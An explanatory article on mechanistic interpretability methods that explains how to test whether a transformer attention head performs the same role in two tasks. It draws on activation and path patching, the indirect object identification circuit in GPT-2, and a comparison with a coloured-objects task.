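# Testing whether a transformer component does the same job in two tasks

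## Where a component acts and what it does there

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at a single word. Researchers also identify features inside both, which are patterns of activity that represent something recognisable. Any of these counts as a component if an experimenter can intervene on it. For a given task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour.

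Circuits for different tasks often share components. If the same attention head appears in two circuits, then it matters in both tasks, which is called locational reuse. Functional reuse is the further claim that the head plays the same role in both tasks. A component's role consists of what it reads, what it writes, which later components use the result, and how that affects the output.

Showing that a component matters in two tasks does not show that it does the same job in both. Researchers include a head in a circuit when disturbing it makes the model's answers worse, but the size of that effect does not reveal how it came about. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares mechanisms in models of different languages, notes that path patching, the standard tool for finding circuits, only identifies which heads are important when used on its own. A head could be indispensable to two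 tasks for unrelated reasons, or because nearly everything the model does depends on it.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, set the activations of each circuit to zero, and measured accuracy. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which attended 7.9 times as much to the marker that opens the text as to the body of the prompt. Such a head will count as "reused" between addition and science questions, but that wouldn't be a good reason to infer that the model solves both with the same algorithm. The measured overlap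 also depends heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks reached 0.56.

Two tasks can share some of their top heads by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads behind sycophancy with those behind lying. It takes the top $K$ heads for each task, with $K$ near the square root of the total number of heads, so that two unrelated lists would share about one head. It then patches the shared heads to check that they have a causal effect. A shared answer format can also produce overlap, and this is harder to rule out. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on symbolic problems also had positive effects on problems in ordinary language, but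 both versions ended in yes or no. The heads might combine evidence in both versions or only help produce the answer word.

Comparing what heads output reveals more about their function than counting how many heads are shared. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that on average 73% of one class of heads for a task recurred when the prompt style changed, and that these heads produced the same outputs in both styles. But according to the preprint, a head shared by different *tasks* might often produce a different output for each.

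Testing for functional reuse is worth the extra work because it can refute an interpretation. Researchers usually describe a head after studying it on one dataset, and that same dataset is a weak test of the description. Checking whether the description also predicts what the head does on a second task is a stronger test. Functional reuse also affects how much circuits help researchers understand a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a pessimistic case in which a model handles every task differently, so a complete collection of circuits would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. Finding the same heads in several circuits would help only a little, since researchers would still have to work out what each head does in each new task.

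### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector at each token's position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of this running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 without any special connection between them.

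Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Leaving out normalisation, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the streams up to position $i$, $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension, and the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ compares a query from the current position with a key from each position up to and including it, and so determines where the head attends. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head moves: which part of the information at the attended position it takes, and in what form it adds this to the stream. Two heads with identical attention can write quite different things. Trott, in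 *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, who measured how strongly heads attend to the immediately preceding token, accordingly treats his measure as behavioural and says that identifying the heads' function would take a causal intervention.

The formula also shows why a component's location does not determine its function. Within one model, "layer 9, head 6" refers to the same two matrices in every task. (Between models, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out.) But the matrices act on $x$, which depends on the prompt and on everything that earlier layers have written, and the effect of the output depends on which later components read it. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, report heads that respond to different facts, and influence later components differently, when only the task changes.

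MLP layers work on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues compare them to a key-value memory because each neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every next token. The stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for the direct contribution of each head and MLP layer. A component can also influence the logits indirectly by changing what later components compute.

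Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and some are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs depending on the input. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and Li and Subramani note that two tasks relying on different features of one head will still share that head. Finer units come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own feature circuit hurt it more than removing another task's, by 28.3% of baseline accuracy on average, while circuits of heads and MLP layers showed no such gap. The feature circuits were less consistent, however, with few of the same features recurring from one example of a task to the next.

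### Activation patching and path patching

A competent model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. Two prompts like these, which differ minimally but call for different answers, form a counterfactual pair.

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the original prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream computes as usual. The effect is normally measured by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the replacement shrinks this difference, the component's original activation favoured the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend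 this measure partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that probabilities are less suitable because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

Patching an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two patches are not symmetric.

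An activation patch lumps all of a component's influence together. A head that writes the answer straight into the final logits and a head that redirects some later head can produce the same change in logit difference. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, developed it into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. The experimenter chooses a sender and a receiver and runs the model four times:

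1. On the original prompt, saving every activation.
2. On the counterfactual prompt, saving every activation.
3. On the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run. All other heads stay frozen at their values from the first run. Only the receiver's input responds to the change, and the experimenter saves the new value.
4. On the original prompt once more, with the sender left alone and the receiver set to the value from the third run. Later components compute normally. The fall in logit difference, compared with the first run, measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters.

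Wang et al. and Merullo et al. both let the MLP layers recompute in the third run, so a "direct" path between two heads in their studies may pass through MLP layers but not through another head.

If the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, the procedure isolates the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is another head, the experimenter can target only that head's queries, keys or values. A change through the queries alters what the receiving head matches against from its current position, a change through the keys alters how well other positions match that query, and a change through the values alters what the head copies from the positions it attends to. This choice of route makes path patching useful for describing a component's role, since it identifies which later component uses an output and how.

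### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task that Wang and colleagues named Indirect Object Identification, or IOI. The model has to name the recipient (Mary, the indirect object) rather than repeat the giver (John, the subject). It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) runs the task on the same model with sparse features and reports 79.7% accuracy. This figure is presumably lower because a correct answer there has to outscore the whole vocabulary, not only the other name.

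Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names so that no name occurred twice. In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are these:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads supply a similar signal by a different route.
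- **Inhibition heads** act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal there, and write into the queries of the mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- **Mover heads** also act at "to". They attend to the name that remains and raise its logit.

The evidence for these roles goes beyond importance scores, but its strength varies, and it is strong for the mover heads. Wang and colleagues passed the representation of each name through a mover head's output-value matrix and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the inhibition heads, they patched the path into the movers' queries and saw attention shift back towards the first "John". They also built prompts that reversed either the identity of the repeated name or its position. The inhibition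 heads carried both pieces of information, and position had the larger effect. The logit difference was roughly $2.31\,S_{pos}+0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each $S$ is $1$ for an intact signal and $-1$ for a reversed one. Wang and colleagues list several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they omitted for lack of time.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It retained 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head was replaced by its average activation, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for subsets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these subsets produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, which is large compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Removing all the main mover heads at once lowered the logit difference by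 only 5%, because other heads that normally do not move the name to the output then did so. A component with a low importance score may therefore still be able to do the job.

### Possible outcomes for two tasks

With an account like this, a researcher can check what carries over to a second task. Merullo and colleagues did this with Colored Objects, in which a model has to name the colour of one of several listed objects. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two operations within one task, tracking which objects are in which boxes. They concluded that operations can share components without working similarly, and can work similarly without sharing components. Comparing roles as well as components therefore gives four possible outcomes, which a list of shared heads alone would not distinguish well.

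| Outcome | Result of comparing lists of important heads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same component, same role | Shared | In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found the same mover heads copying names in IOI and colour words in Colored Objects. |
| Same component, different role | Shared | Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, known for continuing repeated sequences, supply a position signal in IOI. |
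| Different components, same role | Not shared | In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues found two nearly separate groups of early heads binding objects to boxes, one for the opening description and one for later "put" instructions. |
| Component active in its old role, without useful effect | Usually not shared | Merullo and colleagues found the IOI inhibition heads attending to colour words in Colored Objects, but spreading their signal over right and wrong colours alike. |

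The induction heads are a clean example of a changed role because Wang and colleagues checked what they do in both tasks. On repeated random sequences, two of the heads fit the standard definition, attending to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raising its logit. In IOI, the corresponding token is whatever follows the first "John", and predicting it would not help. The inhibition heads instead use information about where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the model derives this position from the token after the first "John".

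Finding different heads for two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different relation tasks returned different sets of heads, but further testing showed that the sets were not functionally isolated from one another. Several heads can often support the same function, so a search may find one of them for one task and another for the next. Researchers can go beyond comparing lists by measuring cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance on one task survives when only the other task's circuit is left running.

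A component that is active without useful effect is the easiest of the four to miss. Patching it changes the answer little, as if it were idle, and the fact that it is still doing something recognisable can be seen only in its attention and output. Whether this counts as functional reuse depends on which part of the role is meant. The component may read and write much the same things as in the first task without affecting the answer, so a test on a second task has to make separate predictions for what it reads and writes and for its effect on the answer.

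## Stating the role and designing its test on a second task

An experiment can refute a description of a component only if the description predicts particular measurements. A role hypothesis therefore makes a prediction about each of the four parts of a role, including which input of a later component uses the component's output and whether the result helps or hurts the right answer.

Wang and colleagues found four inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, and their account of the sentence about Mary and John translates into these predictions:

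| Part of the role | Prediction in IOI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | At the final "to", the head attends mainly to the second "John" and picks up the signal that earlier heads left there. | The head attends elsewhere, or its output stays the same when that signal changes. |
| Writes | The identity of "John" and the position of its first mention. | Reversing the identity or the position in the head's output does not change where the mover heads attend. |
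| Used by | The queries of the mover heads. | Patching the path into those queries has little effect, or patching the path into the movers' values has just as much. |
| Effect | The mover heads attend less to "John", which raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". | Replacing the output with one from a counterfactual prompt leaves the logit difference unchanged or raises it. |

Attention alone does not show what information a head picks up. On average, the four heads gave 0.51 of their attention at "to" to the second "John", but their output also includes the position of the first "John", which they do not attend to directly. Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier heads supply this information at the second "John", so they patched those heads' outputs. Patching in outputs from sentences with this position altered lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the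 inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. A good hypothesis therefore includes the information a head picks up as well as the word it attends to.

The sign of a head's effect on the answer depends on where the head attends. GPT-2 Small has negative mover heads, which lower the logit of whatever token they attend to. In IOI they attend to the correct name, so they hurt the answer. Merullo and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Medium that also lowers the logit of what it attends to, but it attends to the repeated name and contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Defining the role as "hurts the answer" would therefore describe only one task in one model. It is safer to define it as "lowers the logit of the token it attends to" and work out the sign separately for each task.

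### How general to make the claim

Mover heads and induction heads both copy tokens, so "copies tokens" is too broad a description to fail. It would be true of either on almost any task whose answer appears in the prompt. "Suppresses the repeated name" is too narrow, since it predicts nothing about a task without names or without repetition. A useful description of the inhibition heads lies between these, such as "at the last position, attends to candidate answers that earlier heads have marked, and makes mover heads attend less to them." This applies to a list of colours as well as to names, and it could be false of either. But the word "marked" could still make it unfalsifiable. In IOI the mark is repetition, so a researcher who moves to a task where no candidate repeats should say beforehand what would count as a mark there.

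*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7) at a suitable level. When earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This description does not mention names, although Wang and colleagues had called the head one of two "negative name movers" and speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions. In IOI, the name mover heads predict the correct name, so the same operation hurts performance by lowering that name's logit.

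Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. The weights that control attention also match the description. When the query represents a prediction of some token, they give that token the highest attention score in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues built the queries from input tokens instead of predictions. This suggests that the head isn't only matching similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix both to encode input tokens and to score predictions.

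They then examined the head on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data that covers a wide range of text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head helped most. In 80% of the sample, the same token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The main test removes everything that the description leaves out and measures how much of the head's effect survives. For each token the head attended to, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. To find these, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. They replaced the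 rest with averages, and compared the outcome with a baseline in which they averaged out the head's entire direct effect on the logits:

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and the altered model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

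The description explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only where the contributions came from preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the head's output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part concerns the output. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the description explained 88.1%. These figures are high for an entire training distribution, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare task on which the head does something else. McDougall and colleagues also did not explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

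The general description also covers a task that the old label did not. When a sequence repeats, some heads lower the logit of the token that came next the first time, which is the reverse of what induction heads do. McDougall and colleagues measured this on sequences of random tokens, which contain no names or grammar. Head 10.7 scored highest of all the heads in GPT-2 Small on both this measure and copy suppression in IOI. The two behaviours, which researchers had discovered and named separately, thus appear to be one operation.

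### Choosing the second task

The second task should require the step that the hypothesis describes but look different from the first, since a shared format can produce overlap by itself. Colored Objects suits the IOI circuit because it involves neither names nor giving, but the model still has to select one of several candidates from the prompt and copy it. Merullo and colleagues also tried prompts such as "The capital of France is", whose answer does not appear in the text. They expected to find the mover heads here too, because earlier work on factual recall suggested that late heads extract the capital from the country's position. Most of the components that wrote to the logits were mover heads.

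The hypothesis should also predict where the role will be absent. Merullo and colleagues used a contrast task called Greater-Than, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They expected the model to do this mainly with MLP layers, so they predicted little overlap with the IOI circuit. Three of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's Greater-Than circuit were also in the IOI circuit, and all three were induction heads, which respond to the repeated "17" just as they respond to other repetitions. Greater-Than is therefore a reasonable contrast task for an inhibition head but a poor one for an induction head. Low overall overlap between the circuits is not enough, because the specific role under test must be absent from the contrast task.

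It also helps to try a variant of the original task on which the hypothesised algorithm should fail. The IOI algorithm works only if exactly one of the two names is repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, broke this condition. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so both names repeat and the algorithm, which rules out repeated names, has none left. TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right answer the most repeated name. They ran the full model and the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each type, and then built a new circuit for each variant.

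| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on the variants but still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the full model on these prompts, which were designed to make the circuit fail. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the full model's.

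This success came from the way researchers isolate a circuit, by replacing the activations outside it with averages. The original IOI circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". The extra mentions of "Mary" therefore never reached those heads, and the circuit suppressed "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the usual label for the subject's second mention. Inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but favoured "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit. An isolated circuit can thus perform well on a new task for reasons unrelated to how the full model solves it.

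The new circuits represent the full model more accurately. They contain the same 26 heads, plus 10 extra connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, which carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary". The complete overlap in heads is less surprising given that Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and restored connections to it. But they also repeated the path-patching search and found the same mover and inhibition heads. The most useful result for the role hypothesis is that the signal from the second "Mary" led the inhibition heads to suppress the right answer, while the signal from the second "John" had the opposite effect. This fits the conditional version of the role, in which the heads reduce attention to repeated names whether or not that helps.

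The role does not explain why the model still usually answers "Mary". Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be part of the reason. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2, which favours whichever name appears first, helps decide between the two repeated names. Their evidence is mostly the head's attention pattern.

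Wang and colleagues had earlier run the full model on similar prompts, with a control that is easy to replicate. When the extra sentence repeated the right name, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name, the figures were 3.64 and 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the drop. Variants like these keep most of the original wording, so they provide much more evidence about the algorithm than about whether the role transfers to a different kind of task.

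### What to check before patching

A researcher can first check the hypothesis just by running the model on the second task. They can look at where the head attends, and multiply its output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it directly promotes or demotes.

Attention patterns show which positions a head takes information from, but not whether the model uses that information. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the evidence for this in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that produced the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended words often changed little. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention is useful for generating hypotheses, which then need causal tests. An attention pattern can still count against a hypothesis. In Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium's negative mover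 head gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% to the colours. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign that a head is idle, and Merullo and colleagues found that the head had little effect on the logits in this task.

Direct effects on the logits are most informative for heads that write the answer. Across 500 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how much a mover head attended to a name and how strongly it wrote in that name's direction. The same measurement can mislead for an inhibition head, because it affects the logits mainly through the mover heads. Of the three inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Medium, only one clearly writes against the name it attends to. That head would look like a weak negative mover if judged by direct effects alone, and the other two would have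 no obvious function.

### Designing the patch

Patching between two prompts can reveal only components that respond to the difference between them. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that identify the leader, but misses those that establish that the answer is a country. To test a role, the two prompts should differ only in the information that the hypothesis assigns to the component.

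Suppose the original prompt is the usual sentence, with "Mary" then "John" in the opening clause and "John" as the giver. Rearranging the same two names can change the name signal and the position signal in an inhibition head's output separately:

| Names in the source prompt | What changes in the signal | Predicted logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (the original) | Nothing | 3.30 |
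| Mary, John … Mary | Name and position | −3.30 |
| John, Mary … John | Position only | −1.32 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Name only | 1.32 |

The predictions come from Wang and colleagues' formula for the two signals, given earlier. A positive value favours "Mary". The position-only prompt is a particularly good test because its right answer is also "Mary". If the inhibition heads carried the answer itself, this patch would change nothing, but the formula predicts that the model will switch to "John".

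Patching copies an activation from one position to another, so the positions must correspond. Within a task, researchers choose names and objects that are single tokens and keep the prompts equally long. Merullo and colleagues modified Colored Objects partly for this reason. Positions in different tasks don't line up this way, so the researcher has to match them by what the model does there. The final "to" in IOI corresponds to the colon before the answer in Colored Objects, because the model predicts the next word from both. The second mention of the giver corresponds to the second mention of the object in the question, because duplicate-token heads act at both. These matches are part of the hypothesis, and choosing them after seeing the results would make the hypothesis much easier to confirm.

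The third part of the role hypothesis determines the receiver. Wang and colleagues chose the mover heads' queries as the receiver because the movers' values seemed just to copy names, and because the keys at the right name come too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. For the inhibition heads, they patched all three inputs and found that the values mattered most and the queries had no significant direct effect. On the second task, a researcher should patch into the input that the hypothesis names, even if another input has a larger effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends measuring internal quantities in some cases, such as a mover head's attention to the right name. For an inhibition head, that attention is closer to the predicted effect than the final logits are.

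The way an experimenter corrupts the prompt can determine whether a role is detected. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a name with another name and adding random noise to its representation. Restoring the inhibition heads' values from the clean run recovered the model's performance completely after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had also disrupted the mover heads that receive the inhibition heads' signal. On clean prompts, the mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, while under noise they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Replacing names kept their normal attention pattern, with the two names swapped. A researcher who used noise on the second task might therefore conclude that the inhibition role was absent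 when the noise had disrupted the mover heads that depend on it.

The choice of which word to replace also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second mention of the giver, patching detected only one of GPT-2 Small's three main mover heads, but when they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every method they tried detected all three. If a researcher corrupts different information in the two tasks, the lists of heads may differ for that reason alone.

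One prompt pair is not enough to test a component's role. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers normally sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests narrow variations while exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a hypothesis. For a test on a second task, it makes sense to fix the component, positions and receiver beforehand and then vary the prompts widely.

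### Measuring the effect and ruling out alternatives

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between tasks because a model may be much more confident on one than on the other. Researchers therefore often divide the change by the largest change that a full restoration would produce:

$$\text{normalised effect}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is an average logit difference. "Clean" refers to the original prompt, "corrupted" to the counterfactual one, and "patched" to the counterfactual run with the component's clean activation restored. All three use the same pair of answers. Suppose the clean value is 3.0, the corrupted value is −1.0 and the patched value is 1.8. The effect is then $(1.8+1.0)/(3.0+1.0)=0.70$, so restoring this component recovers 70% of the gap. A negative effect means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer.

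The ratio becomes unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted values is small. If those values were 0.4 and 0, a stray change of 0.1 would count as an effect of 0.25. The gap can easily be this small on a second task that the model performs badly. It is close to zero for the position-only prompt above, where both runs favour "Mary", so the raw logit difference is the better measure there.

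Probability can miss components that hurt the right answer because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, and probability revealed only one of GPT-2 Small's two negative movers, while the logit difference revealed both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a weakness of the logit difference. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. Reporting the two logits separately makes this visible.

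Even a large effect supports the hypothesis only if comparable interventions do not produce it too. Three controls cover the most likely alternatives:

- Apply the same intervention to random heads from the same layers. Merullo and colleagues blocked three content gatherer heads, which bring information about the question to the last position, from attending to the question in Colored Objects. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what a model would get by guessing among the three colours. With random heads from the same layers, it averaged 49.9%.
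- Patch the same sender into the receiver's other inputs. If an inhibition head affects the mover heads' values or keys as much as their queries, it may be influencing them in some way other than redirecting attention.
- Run the same patch on the contrast task. A similar effect there would suggest that the component supports the model's predictions in general.

In the invented example, an effect of 0.70 would be good evidence if random heads gave about 0.05, but weak evidence if they gave 0.60. When the activation comes from a different task, unrelated donor prompts provide a further control.

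A null result needs checking in both patching directions. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one changes little, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers most of the behaviour. If the job requires both heads, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one breaks the behaviour. Other heads may also compensate for a disrupted head, so a small effect in one direction does not show that the role is missing from the second task.

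## A role followed from one task to another: from names to coloured objects

By 2023, researchers had seen very general components such as induction heads recur across tasks, but they had not shown that a larger piece of a circuit could recur too. Merullo and colleagues looked for such a piece by comparing IOI with Colored Objects. GPT-2 Small did poorly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and first had to reproduce the IOI circuit in it. Even GPT-2 Medium was already small and old when they presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in May 2024.

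A typical IOI prompt in the study introduces Matthew and Robert, who "had a lot of fun at the school", and continues with "Robert gave a ring to". GPT-2 Medium gave "Matthew" a higher probability than "Robert" on all 1,000 prompts of this kind. A Colored Objects prompt begins with a solved example and then asks a second question in the same form, such as "On the table, there is a green mug, a black pen, and a yellow ball. What color is the mug?", followed by "A:". The model always answered with one of the three colours in the second question, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

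### Tracing the Colored Objects circuit

The question in each Colored Objects prompt's counterfactual is about a different object from the same list. Patching between the two prompts therefore finds only components that help to choose among the three colours. Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using the heads they found at each stage as the receivers for the next.

| Receiver | Heads found in IOI | Heads found in Colored Objects |
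|---|---|---|
| Logits at the last position | Mover heads and one negative mover, 19.1 | Mover heads, mostly the same ones |
| Queries of the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 |
| Values of the heads in the row above | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Duplicate-token and induction heads, mostly the same ones |

(One appendix gives the third inhibition head as 13.14, which matters to anyone who wants to replicate the study.)

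Two mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference in Colored Objects. Both also copy names in IOI. Head 15.14 ranks first for colours, but head 18.5 is much more important for names.

The content gatherer heads act at the colon, where the model predicts its answer. They attend mainly to the object in the question, here the second "mug", and to the word "color". At the second "mug" they read a signal from duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3, which attend back to the first "mug" or to the token after it.

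Both circuits therefore detect a repetition and use it to decide what to copy. In IOI, the signal steers the mover heads away from the repeated word, which is the wrong answer, whereas in Colored Objects it steers them towards the colour of the repeated object. The signal in Colored Objects presumably must include positional information. Each position in a transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and "green" comes before "mug", so nothing stored at "green" can record which object it describes.

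### What the shared heads have in common

To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage for each task. This gave 32 heads in total, of which 25 appeared in both circuits, a Jaccard index of 78%. Four appeared only in the IOI circuit (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). The overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two.

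The exact figure is less certain. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the smallest threshold that included the heads they had identified for both tasks, and they describe measuring overlap as an unsolved problem. They also counted only attention heads. Li and Subramani later found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers, so a count that includes MLPs measures something different.

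The evidence for a shared role is strongest for the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues compared each head's output with the embedding of the colour word it attended to, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. The more a head attended to a colour, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that colour's embedding. The same heads had shown this relationship with names. In both tasks, they also contribute directly to the logits in favour of the right answer. In the coloured-objects task, however, their queries come from content gatherers instead of inhibition heads.

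One mover head, 19.15, attends too strongly to "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", whenever the colour is on the list. It also copies "brown" from the solved example at the start of the prompt, and this bias causes a large share of the model's errors. The head still copies the token it attends to, but a complete account of its role would have to include its bias towards particular words.

Merullo and colleagues tested the duplicate-token and induction heads outside both tasks by running a standard detector on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads that mattered at this stage of both circuits scored highly as duplicate-token or induction heads, and their attention in Colored Objects is consistent with those roles. These heads read and write similar things in both tasks, but different later components use their output. In the names task, they feed the values of the inhibition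 heads, and the result rules out a candidate, whereas in Colored Objects they feed the values of the content gatherers, and the result helps to select one. Calling all 25 heads "reused" hides this difference between the mover heads and the duplicate-token and induction heads.

The content gatherer heads are not evidence of reuse between these two tasks, but Merullo and colleagues tested their role more directly than that of any other group of heads. Blocking their attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, compared with 49.9% when the same attention was blocked in random heads. This removed nearly all of the model's 16-point advantage over guessing. Blocking their attention to the object word alone had about the same effect, as did setting their output to zero. Blocking their attention to the word "color" did not reduce accuracy. This doesn't show that the heads make no use of the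 word, because other parts of the prompt also indicate that the answer should be a colour.

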